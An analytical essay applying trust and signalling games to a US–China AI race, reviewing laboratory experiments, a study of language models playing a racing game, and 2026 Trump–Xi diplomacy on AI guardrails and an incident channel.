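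Good verification can also make a rival's beliefs matter less. If an assurance-type Beijing could see Washington stop, and could respond before Washington restarted, then like the second mover described earlier, it would not need to trust Washington. Washington has no such protection unless Beijing accepts similar limits, and a chicken-type Beijing would be more tempted to race once it was sure Washington had stopped.

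## What happens when people play these games in the laboratory?

The models of trust and signalling assume that players work out what a rival's actions reveal and respond accordingly. Experimenters can test this directly because they know each player's payoffs more clearly than a historian can know a government's. They can give each player a type by setting what the player earns from each outcome, and they can tell everyone the odds of meeting each type.

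### A test of Kydd's reassurance game

Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's two-round game with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University. A computer paired them at random and made each an assurance type or a hawkish type. Players knew their own type, but knew only the probability (one third, one half or two thirds) that their partner was an assurance type. In the second round they earned the following amounts.

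| Outcome for a player | Assurance type | Hawkish type |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| It defects and its partner cooperates (T) | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect (P) | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| It cooperates and its partner defects (S) | $0 | $0 |

First-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2. After the first round, each player saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a $0.50 reward, and said how confident they were in the guess. Players played the game 24 to 43 times per session, with a new random pairing each time.

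Yoder and Haynes chose conditions to favour cooperation. In preliminary trials with trust always at one third, players had cooperated far less than the model predicted, so the main experiment added higher levels of trust. It used 18 combinations of trust and stakes. The model predicted that assurance types would cooperate in the first round in 17 of these, and that two assurance types would always cooperate in the second round in 14 of them.

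As predicted, hawkish types stopped cooperating at lower first-round stakes than assurance types did, so cooperation at higher stakes was better evidence of a player's type. Assurance types made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Players' trust also rose more after a partner had cooperated at high stakes. Pairs of assurance types were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's theory implies.

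But they cooperated much less often than the model predicted. Averaged over all levels of trust, the best rate of mutual cooperation between assurance types was just over 40%. With trust at two thirds, the best rate was 54%. The model predicted 100%, because at that level of trust an assurance type should cooperate even if it learned nothing from the first round.

A pair fails to cooperate if either member defects, so individual players cooperated more often than these rates suggest. If the two players' choices were independent, a 54% rate for pairs would mean that each cooperated about 73% of the time. But one state is enough to start an AI race, so the rate for pairs is more relevant.

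Initial trust also mattered. When it was one third, pairs of assurance types failed to reach mutual cooperation 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. This is evidence against Kydd's conclusion that low trust need not prevent reassurance, although players may have missed the narrower range of first steps that works when trust is low.

Many of the players who defected were too cautious. Yoder and Haynes looked at the conditions in which cooperating first was sensible, given how other players actually behaved, and found that assurance types still defected 43% of the time. With trust at two thirds and first-round stakes at 0.6 times the second-round stakes, players who cooperated first could expect to earn $0.91, and those who defected $0.65.

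Dislike of risk may explain part of this, but defectors were also worse at judging their partners. After seeing a partner cooperate, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for cooperators. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for cooperators. Players' behaviour hardly changed with practice over a session.

Yoder and Haynes conclude that the worst-case thinking described by offensive realists is a trait of some people, and that uncertainty does not make it rational for everyone. Even so, a few pessimists make caution more reasonable for others. In a single play of this game with trust at two thirds, an assurance type should cooperate only if it is at least 75% sure that another assurance type would too.

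### Does talk help when payoffs are private?

Yoder and Haynes's players could signal only through their choices. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, let players exchange messages in an experiment based on Baliga and Sjöström's arms race game, in which even a small chance of a hawkish rival can make every type of player race. Players armed less often when they could talk first, even where theory predicts that everyone would arm without talk. This supports the prediction that talk alone can reduce racing. It is weaker evidence for Baliga and Sjöström's explanation, because talk could also help if people are more honest than the theory assumes.

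Khan also tested whether a third party could provoke a conflict by publicly recommending a strategy. In some treatments more players chose the aggressive strategy after a recommendation, but no difference was statistically significant. Khan suggests that players may have ignored the messages, thought the peaceful choice was safe, or disliked unequal outcomes.

Other experiments suggest that people are often honest about private information. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) used the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Players had private information about their own payoffs and described it truthfully about 80% of the time. They earned more when only one could speak than when both could.

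Cox and Stoddard studied uncertainty about a fact that affected every player, which is closer to the uncertainty about AI risk. Three players decided how much to contribute to a common fund whose rate of return was either high or low. Each received private evidence about the rate, and then they exchanged free messages. All three gained if everyone told the truth, but each had a reason to exaggerate the return so that the others would contribute more.

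Most messages were truthful, and they influenced contributions. When Cox and Stoddard increased the reward for exaggerating, players told the truth less often and gained less from talking. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, talk about a shared danger fails because players with bad evidence copy whatever message persuades the rival. Given these results, the model may be too pessimistic about people with little to gain from a lie, but a government that could win an AI race by misleading its rival has a great deal to gain.

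*Cheap talk in the game of chicken*, a master's thesis at Massey University, tested free messages with 180 participants. The messages did not significantly raise the share of pairs that reached an equilibrium, in which one player stands firm and the other yields. Players became more cooperative when both could send messages, but when only one could, senders used the message to take charge of the game. A chicken-type government that could speak first might likewise announce that it was going to race, which is the opposite of what talks about restraint are meant to achieve.

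### When players cannot see each other's weapons

Fear can also start an arms race when nobody has been given a reason to be hostile. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, paired 228 students at Monash University for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. Players could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all past lottery earnings and 90% of future ones. If the two had equal numbers, the strike ruined both, and if the attacker had fewer, it ruined only the attacker. (The instructions used neutral words, such as "token" for a rocket.)

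A player who cared only about money would never strike, because a strike cost money and gained nothing. If two such players were each sure that the other cared only about money, neither would need rockets. Players who armed for protection therefore suspected that their partner might be spiteful, or frightened enough to strike first. Abbink and colleagues had not assigned these motives to anyone, so the players brought this doubt with them.

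| Condition | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can see each other's rockets | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Neither can see the other's rockets | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and they can trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

When players could see each other's rockets, one player gained a lead in 17 pairs. The leader struck at once in nine of these pairs and later in four more. When players could not see each other's rockets, nobody knew when a strike was safe. All three strikes in that condition ruined both players, and one of the attackers admitted it was a mistake.

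Hiding arsenals made attacks much rarer but did not significantly change how much players spent on weapons. Spending was lower when one player started ahead, partly because many of those pairs stopped competing after an early strike. Nine of the players with a head start struck in the first round. Trade made strikes less common in these unequal pairs. Players who could trade could choose each round to split AU$7 instead of taking their lottery earnings, which always totaled less, but a strike ended that option.

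The hidden fact was capability, so the results bear on Emery-Xu and colleagues' question about whether openness makes a race safer. They do not show what happens when a state hides how much it fears a catastrophe. The rockets were also harmless until somebody chose to strike, whereas AI development could cause a disaster without anyone intending it.

### Racing when everyone knows the risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) made the danger part of the race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round,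 so its expected length was nine rounds.

| Points earned per round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had advanced furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

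The payoffs from always choosing Safe or always choosing Unsafe show which of the earlier games this race resembles. With a maximum risk of 60%, for example, a player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe can expect

T = 0.4 × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = 48.6

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | T, P, R, S |
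| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | R, T, P, S |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | R, T, P, S |

When the risk is 10%, players do better if both race than if both hold back. At 60% and 90%, they face an assurance game. If they had only these two plans, a player at 60% should hold back only if it thought the chance of its rival racing was 32% or less. At 90%, it should hold back unless it was more than 97% sure that its rival would race. One would therefore expect players to be much more cautious at the highest risk.

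The players did not behave this way. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also measured players' willingness to gamble separately, and it did not predict who chose Unsafe.

One reason may be that players were not limited to the two simple plans. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. At a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback and yields an expected 99.4 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout. Players therefore still have an incentive to choose Unsafe once, even when choosing it in every round would very likely cause a setback.

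Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. In a fairly even race, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. Falling behind may well encourage recklessness, but a new experiment would have to test this directly.

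Participants in this study knew the maximum risk from the instructions and could see on screen how much risk each player had built up. Both players also had the same payoffs. The results therefore bear on racing when the risk is known, not when players are unsure what a rival believes. The game also left out the shared danger of an AI race, because a rival's setback did not harm a player who held back.

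### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, again with the risk levels stated. They compared seven models with Fernández Domingos and Han's human participants over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
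| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Human games included all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Humans responded mainly to the rival's previous move, while some models responded more to the stated risk or to the gap between the players.

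A model may also make a legal move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. The seven models in the comparison may do better, but their choices alone cannot show that they understood the risks. Simulated players are therefore a poor substitute for people in studies of how governments would behave.

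### From students to governments

Students are also an imperfect substitute for officials. Yoder and Haynes argue that officials probably reason more carefully about strategy. If so, the finding that costly cooperation builds trust should hold for officials too, but governments might cooperate more often than the students did. Yoder and Haynes also cite research in which military officers collected less information than students and were more reluctant to do nothing, so experience does not necessarily make people more patient with a rival.

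The stakes were tiny. Purdue students could lose a dollar by trusting the wrong partner, and participants in the AI race were competing for £2. Small sums can make people careless, which would add noise to the results. They also remove the fear of a disastrous loss. In the assurance model, that fear greatly raises the trust a state needs to cooperate, so governments could cooperate even less than students, despite having advisers and more time to think.

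Assigning types through payoffs creates a different problem, because participants may care about more than the money. A student with hawkish payoffs may still dislike cheating a partner, and one with assurance payoffs may enjoy winning. Some of the moves that Yoder and Haynes count as departures from the model may be sensible choices given those preferences.

The experimenters also told both players the exact odds of each type. Governments do not know these odds, and each may be wrong about what odds the other has in mind. Players who struggled to cooperate when told there was a two-thirds chance that the other was trustworthy had an easier task in this respect than Washington and Beijing. For these reasons, the experiments are better evidence of how behaviour changes when a signal costs more than of how often two governments would race.

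### An experiment with private fears

A direct test would give two players different private estimates of the danger of a catastrophe that would harm both. Suppose each player starts with $10. Winning a race adds $1, losing it costs $5, and a catastrophe costs both players $9. If both hold back, each keeps the $10. The computer sets the danger to high or low with equal probability and doesn't tell the players which.

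| Danger | Lone-race risk | Mutual-race risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18% | 23% |
| Low | 2% | 7% |

Each player then receives separate evidence about the danger, and each player's evidence is right 80% of the time. Alarming evidence makes a player an assurance type and reassuring evidence makes a player hawkish, as in the earlier example of two governments with separate evidence.

Players would see only their own evidence in one condition and also their rival's in the other. The main comparison is between pairs in which both players have alarming evidence, about a third of all pairs. If the evidence is private, an alarmed player who holds back can expect to finish with $8.27, even if sure that an alarmed rival would hold back too. Racing gives an expected $8.54, so theory predicts that both will race. If each can see that the other is alarmed, both can hold back and keep $10 each, whereas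 a player who raced alone could expect $9.29.

Showing players each other's evidence would tell an alarmed player that the rival was worried, but it would also give that player a second reason to think the danger was high. Experimenters could separate these effects by paying players for accurate guesses about both the danger and the rival's estimate, as Yoder and Haynes did for guesses about types. Another group could play against a computer that raced a stated share of the time, which would show how people respond to the danger when they do not have to guess a rival's beliefs.

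Experiments on chicken types need a different design. The chicken type in the running example puts the lone-race risk at 5% and the mutual-race risk at 20%. If it learned that its rival had equally reliable but reassuring evidence, it would lower the mutual-race risk to 15%. Its P would then be −1.35, slightly above its S of −1.4, so it would no longer give way.

To avoid this, experimenters could tell everyone the risks but keep each player's loss from a catastrophe private. With risks of 5% and 20%, and a loss of $1 for coming second, a player who would lose $9 in a catastrophe is a chicken type and one who would lose $4 is hawkish. If 60% of players are hawkish, theory predicts that chicken types who cannot see each other's losses will always hold back. If players can see each other's losses, two chicken types should each race about 56% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. This version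 would test the effect of uncertainty about how much a rival would lose in a catastrophe, but not about how likely the rival thinks one is. Either version could add a stage in which players send free messages or give up money before choosing, to test whether worried players can convince their rivals that they are worried.

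## What do Washington and Beijing know of each other's fears?

Researchers can only learn what a government fears by asking its officials or inferring it from what they say and do. During the Cold War, the psychologist Scott Plous surveyed politicians about the nuclear arms race to find out which strategic game each superpower thought it was playing. There seems to be no similar survey on AI, so the evidence about Washington and Beijing comes from speeches, official summaries of meetings and policy decisions.

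### The arms race as a perceptual dilemma

Game theorists usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Plous (1985) suggested a different model in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, drawing on surveys of the US Senate and of stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and on public declarations by both sides. He concluded that the two superpowers perceived different payoffs, and that neither side's perception matched the real ones.

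Plous called this a "perceptual dilemma". Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, gives three conditions for one:

- Both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to any other outcome.
- Both want above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms.
- Each thinks the other would most like to arm alone.

Each side therefore ranks R first and S last, as the assurance type does, but believes that its rival ranks T first. The models of trust allow for this mistake, and Plous argued that the superpowers had made it.

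Plous thought American and Soviet preferences did resemble a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, so the two sides had not always misread each other. This partly agrees with Kydd, who thought most of the mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. But they seem to disagree about timing, since Plous first proposed the perceptual dilemma in 1985, two years before the treaty that Kydd treats as the first important costly signal from Moscow.

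The third condition does not establish whether a state would give way to a determined rival, which matters a great deal for AI. Hawkish and chicken types both rank arming alone (T) first, so a senator who was sure that Moscow most wanted to arm alone might still not have known whether it would back down. A survey of American and Chinese officials would need to ask how each side ranks all four outcomes.

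Even a full ranking would commit the respondent to nothing. Most politicians know that mutual disarmament is the respectable first choice, so a senator who would have preferred to arm alone had reason to hide it. The evidence about Soviet preferences was weaker still, because it did not come from Soviet leaders. Plous later asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what American and Soviet leaders wanted. They had less reason to flatter anyone, since they were not describing themselves. But they were guessing, and both countries were friendly with Washington.

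Whether a race is a perceptual dilemma affects what a state can do about it. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) had participants play either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma and varied the strategy they faced. A "status quo" strategy kept them competitive in both games. Disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense, because a hawkish player does better by exploiting a friendly move, while an assurance type that has misjudged its rival can learn from one. In 1993, Plous recommended a clear, time-limited series of such initiatives. The time limit caps what a state loses if its rival is hawkish.

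### What Washington says and does

When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, Donald Trump publicly resisted new limits on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that he intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that he dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said the United States could not let China take the lead.

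Taken at face value, these statements describe a hawkish state. Dismissing the idea of a takeover implies a low estimate of the risk, and insisting that China must not lead implies that S is very bad. But a chicken type would want to say the same things, since Beijing is more likely to give way if it thinks Washington is unafraid. American officials were also less dismissive in private than Trump was in public. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes discussions with China that were under way while Trump was rejecting guardrails.

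Trump then changed his position. On 20 November, after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he said that AI "may be too super" and that they would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that he gave no details of the guardrails or when the two governments would negotiate them. He may have become more worried, as growing technology outages had recently led him to replace the White House cyber director. He may also have wanted something to show for a trip that had produced little else.

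American policy has mostly tried to make AI development safer without slowing it. In a voluntary accord signed at the end of September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia promised stronger internal oversight of their models, and on 3 December they agreed deadlines with the White House. The White House statement, quoted by Sputnik, commits the companies to hire external auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The technical controls are meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the companies will try to convene independent board committees by the January deadline to check compliance.

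These measures show that the administration takes some kinds of loss of control seriously, but not that it would slow AI development, since none of them limits how fast companies can go. Even a hawkish state can fear a catastrophe, and so have good reason to want auditors. Controls that worked well enough could even make racing more attractive by lowering the risk.

Other policies speed up the American side of the race or slow down the Chinese side. Trump wants more data centres in the United States and says he will not let American companies build them abroad. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, according to The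 Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

A lead can make even a worried state less willing to hold back. Suppose the original assurance type raises its chance of winning a mutual race from one half to three quarters. Its P rises from −1.8 to −1.4, and the trust it needs before it will hold back rises from 44% to 62%. Its rival's chance falls to one quarter. If the rival is also an assurance type, its P falls to −2.2, the same as its S, so it needs almost no trust to hold back. Chip controls could therefore make a worried Beijing more willing to hold back and a worried Washington less willing. This would change if Washington's lead became so large that it could pause and still expect to win, as in the Subversion world that Roussel and colleagues describe.

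### What Beijing says and does

Xi's public position on AI has been steadier than Trump's. At the White House in September, he urged safeguards while Trump resisted them, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). According to China's official summary of the talks, he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). In Shenzhen, according to the state news agency Xinhua, he said they should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

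These phrases cover several different fears. Misuse means that people do harm with a system that works as they intend. A government that fears misuse by criminals or foreign enemies can still race while guarding its systems closely. Keeping AI under human control could mean preventing the catastrophe in the models, in which developers lose control of a system, or only that officials, not machines, should make important decisions. Xi's words are consistent with a high estimate of catastrophic risk, but he does not give one or indicate whether he thinks racing is more dangerous when both countries do it than when only one does.

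Outsiders also read these phrases in official summaries, which show what Beijing wants foreigners and its own officials to hear. The phrases may still be sincere. A leader who wanted to sound relaxed about AI, as a chicken type might, would be unlikely to choose them.

Chinese conduct, like American conduct, points towards continued competition. Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, and Bessent thinks this is because China is building its own supply. Roytburg adds that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall such a model if it later proves dangerous. A government that feared losing control of current systems might limit these releases, but one that feared only much more powerful future systems could allow them.

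Company plans are another clue. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. The announcement shows that a large Chinese company could openly pursue superintelligence. It is weaker evidence of what Xi fears, since he may expect such plans to fail or take a long time, or may intend to step in later.

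### One dialogue, two accounts

The two governments were discussing AI well before they announced a formal dialogue. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reports that in July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" on AI that the two leaders had already reached. In September, American and Chinese teams held talks on AI alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI talks as candid, in-depth and constructive.

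The White House announced the dialogue on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements. Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They gave the dialogue different names and later differed in what they said about the military.

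| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should remain under human control |

Trump prefers to call artificial intelligence of every kind "super intelligence". The American statement therefore does not mean that the two governments had opened talks about systems far beyond human ability, which is the term's technical meaning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the term, yet the State Council went on writing "AI". In November, Trump again said that Xi liked the term. The name itself is unimportant, but the episode shows how easily one government can misreport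 what the other thinks, even just after their leaders have met.

The difference over military AI matters more. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned no specific limits on military systems. According to the same article, Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would be broader if both sides accept Bessent's version. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

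Whichever version is right, it is weak evidence of either government's willingness to hold back from racing. An army can require an officer to approve every strike while laboratories in the same country train more powerful systems as fast as they can. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition.

Each side could eventually learn more about the other's fears through the incident channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several analysts' views on how it might work. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an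 accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks.

The alert threshold a government proposes would be some evidence of its concerns. A government that wanted alerts only about attacks on its hospitals would seem to fear misuse or damage, while one that also wanted alerts about strange behaviour inside a laboratory would seem to fear losing control. On 17 November, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

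Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If both governments ran the same tests, they would have less reason to disagree about how dangerous the systems are, though they might still value winning very differently. Bessent described the Shenzhen summit as the occasion to advance the dialogue, so it is unclear whether experts also held a separate exchange in November.

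### What each side thinks the other believes

A government deciding whether to race has to estimate how much its rival fears catastrophe. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly how it makes that estimate. Officials who have just opened a dialogue have little reason to say they think the other side is exaggerating the danger or hiding how worried it is. The best available evidence of what they think is their remarks on other subjects.

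Bessent came fairly close to the subject on 10 November, when he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences, and that their approaches to challenges would not always converge. These remarks express general doubt about Chinese aims and policies, but Beijing cannot learn from them whether Washington thinks Xi is sincere when he speaks about human control.

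Ten days later, Bessent gave a clearer example of how talk about danger can serve competition. He called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. This resembles Tan's "saviour premium", in which a state races because it thinks its own systems are safer than its rival's. Bessent may well be right about the cyberattacks. But a Chinese official who hears American warnings about AI alongside a promise to stay ahead, and sees new chip restrictions in the same week, has reason to suspect that the warnings are meant to slow only China.

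Beijing's statements are open to similar doubt. China trails the United States in advanced chips, and joint limits might give it time to catch up, so a Chinese leader could recommend safeguards to Washington even without fearing catastrophe. Trump insisted that regulation would help China, which suggests that he saw limits as an advantage for Beijing. But he was talking mainly about American rules, and he could hold that view without doubting Xi's sincerity.

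The same argument appears in American debate about domestic proposals. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which answered the call for a prohibition on superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba's roadmap and saying that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This reply treats Chinese ambition as a fact but omits Chinese fear. Like the British railway memo that Jervis criticized, it also omits the possibility that both sides might hold back.

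Analysts also differ over how well either government understands the danger. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. In a panel discussion reported by VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. That advice makes most sense if their understanding is still incomplete. The Lowy Institute article gives no evidence of what either country's leaders have concluded, so its claim is better read as a hypothesis. If it were true, both states would prefer a mutual race to holding back alone, which rules out the chicken type but fits both the hawkish and assurance types.

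McGuire also said that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to think it can catch up. That belief could hide any fear Beijing has, because a state that sees a chance to win may race hard even if it thinks the risk is high. He thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

### Whose belief counts as the state's?

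These games give each state a single belief about the danger, but people in a real government hold different beliefs, and the one that matters depends on who makes the decision. If Anthropic or Alibaba can slow its own development without asking anyone, its managers' fears can change the pace of the race. Only the two governments can agree to limits that bind every company in both countries, so Trump's and Xi's fears matter much more for that decision.

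Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed Dario Amodei's September call for slower development, but Trump rejected it. If Beijing assumed that the US government shared the companies' alarm, it overestimated Washington's fear. An American who judged Beijing's fear by Alibaba's roadmap could underestimate it.

Public opinion is also a poor guide to a government's fears. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Trump's position in September was far from this. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters in both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres, but KJZZ attributes the criticism of these sites to noise and environmental damage. A government could limit data centres for those reasons without fearing catastrophe at all, and might resume building them if it found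 a quieter way to do so.

Trump's cabinet is also divided about China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken what KJZZ calls a more hawkish view. They disagree about how far to limit a rival's capability, which doesn't show how likely either man thinks a catastrophe is. Bessent has played down the difference, saying that all officials are committed to following Trump's instructions. If he is right, Beijing mainly needs to know what Trump believes, but it has seen him change his public position within two months.

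Elections add another source of doubt. Suppose an agreement to hold back has to last beyond January 2029, when the United States will have a new president. Even if Beijing were certain that Washington was an assurance type under Trump, it might think his successor was as likely to be hawkish as not. Its trust over the longer period would then be only 50%. That is enough for the original assurance type, which needs 44%, but not for one that values losing at −3 and needs 72%. The voluntary accord does little to reduce this doubt, because a new president could drop it without changing any law.

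Xi does not face a contested national election, so foreign governments have less reason to expect a change of leader in Beijing on a known date. They also have fewer chances to hear rival politicians explain what they would do about AI. Xi could still change his mind, and outsiders might learn of it late.

### Placing the two states among the types

Most of what the two governments have said and done would make sense for more than one type.

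| What a government does | Hawkish | Chicken | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes joint guardrails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says it must not fall behind | Yes | Yes, if bluffing | Yes |
| Asks its own companies to be more careful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Races when sure that its rival will race | Yes | No | Yes |
| Holds back when sure that its rival has stopped | No | No | Yes |

The first row is the least obvious. All three types prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so all three can sincerely ask for limits that apply to both sides. They differ in what they do when one side could break the limits and still benefit from the other's restraint. Trump's "joint guardrails" and Xi's call to prevent risks together are therefore welcome, but they are almost no evidence of which type either side is.

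We would learn much more from the last two rows. Both governments still support rapid development while the other does the same, which counts somewhat against the chicken type. But a chicken type would also keep going if it hoped its rival would give way, and McGuire's remark that China thinks it can catch up allows for that possibility. There is no evidence yet for the last row, because neither government has had a rival that verifiably stopped.

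Beijing can read Trump's change of position in two ways, and its trust in Washington depends on which it chooses. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that Beijing began September with 40% trust in Washington, and thought an assurance-type Washington had a 30% chance of publicly rejecting guardrails and a hawkish one a 60% chance. The September statements would then lower its trust to 25%. Suppose it also gave an assurance type an 80% chance of announcing joint guardrails in November, and a hawkish type a 50% chance. If Beijing counted both the statements and the announcement as evidence, its trust would recover to only 35%, which is too low for restraint. If it instead concluded that events in the autumn had changed Trump's mind, it would disregard the September statements, and the announcement would raise its trust from 40% to 52%, which is enough.

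On the public evidence, Washington looked most like a hawkish type in September, and by late November it could have been either a hawkish or an assurance type. Beijing has sounded more like an assurance type throughout, but it gives up little by sounding that way while it is behind. A better test for Washington would be whether it accepts limits on its own laboratories if inspectors can confirm that Chinese ones are complying. For Beijing, the test could be whether it accepts a verified limit on computing power. A Chinese refusal would be harder to interpret, because a limit that froze both countries at their present levels would leave China behind, and even a frightened government might turn that down.
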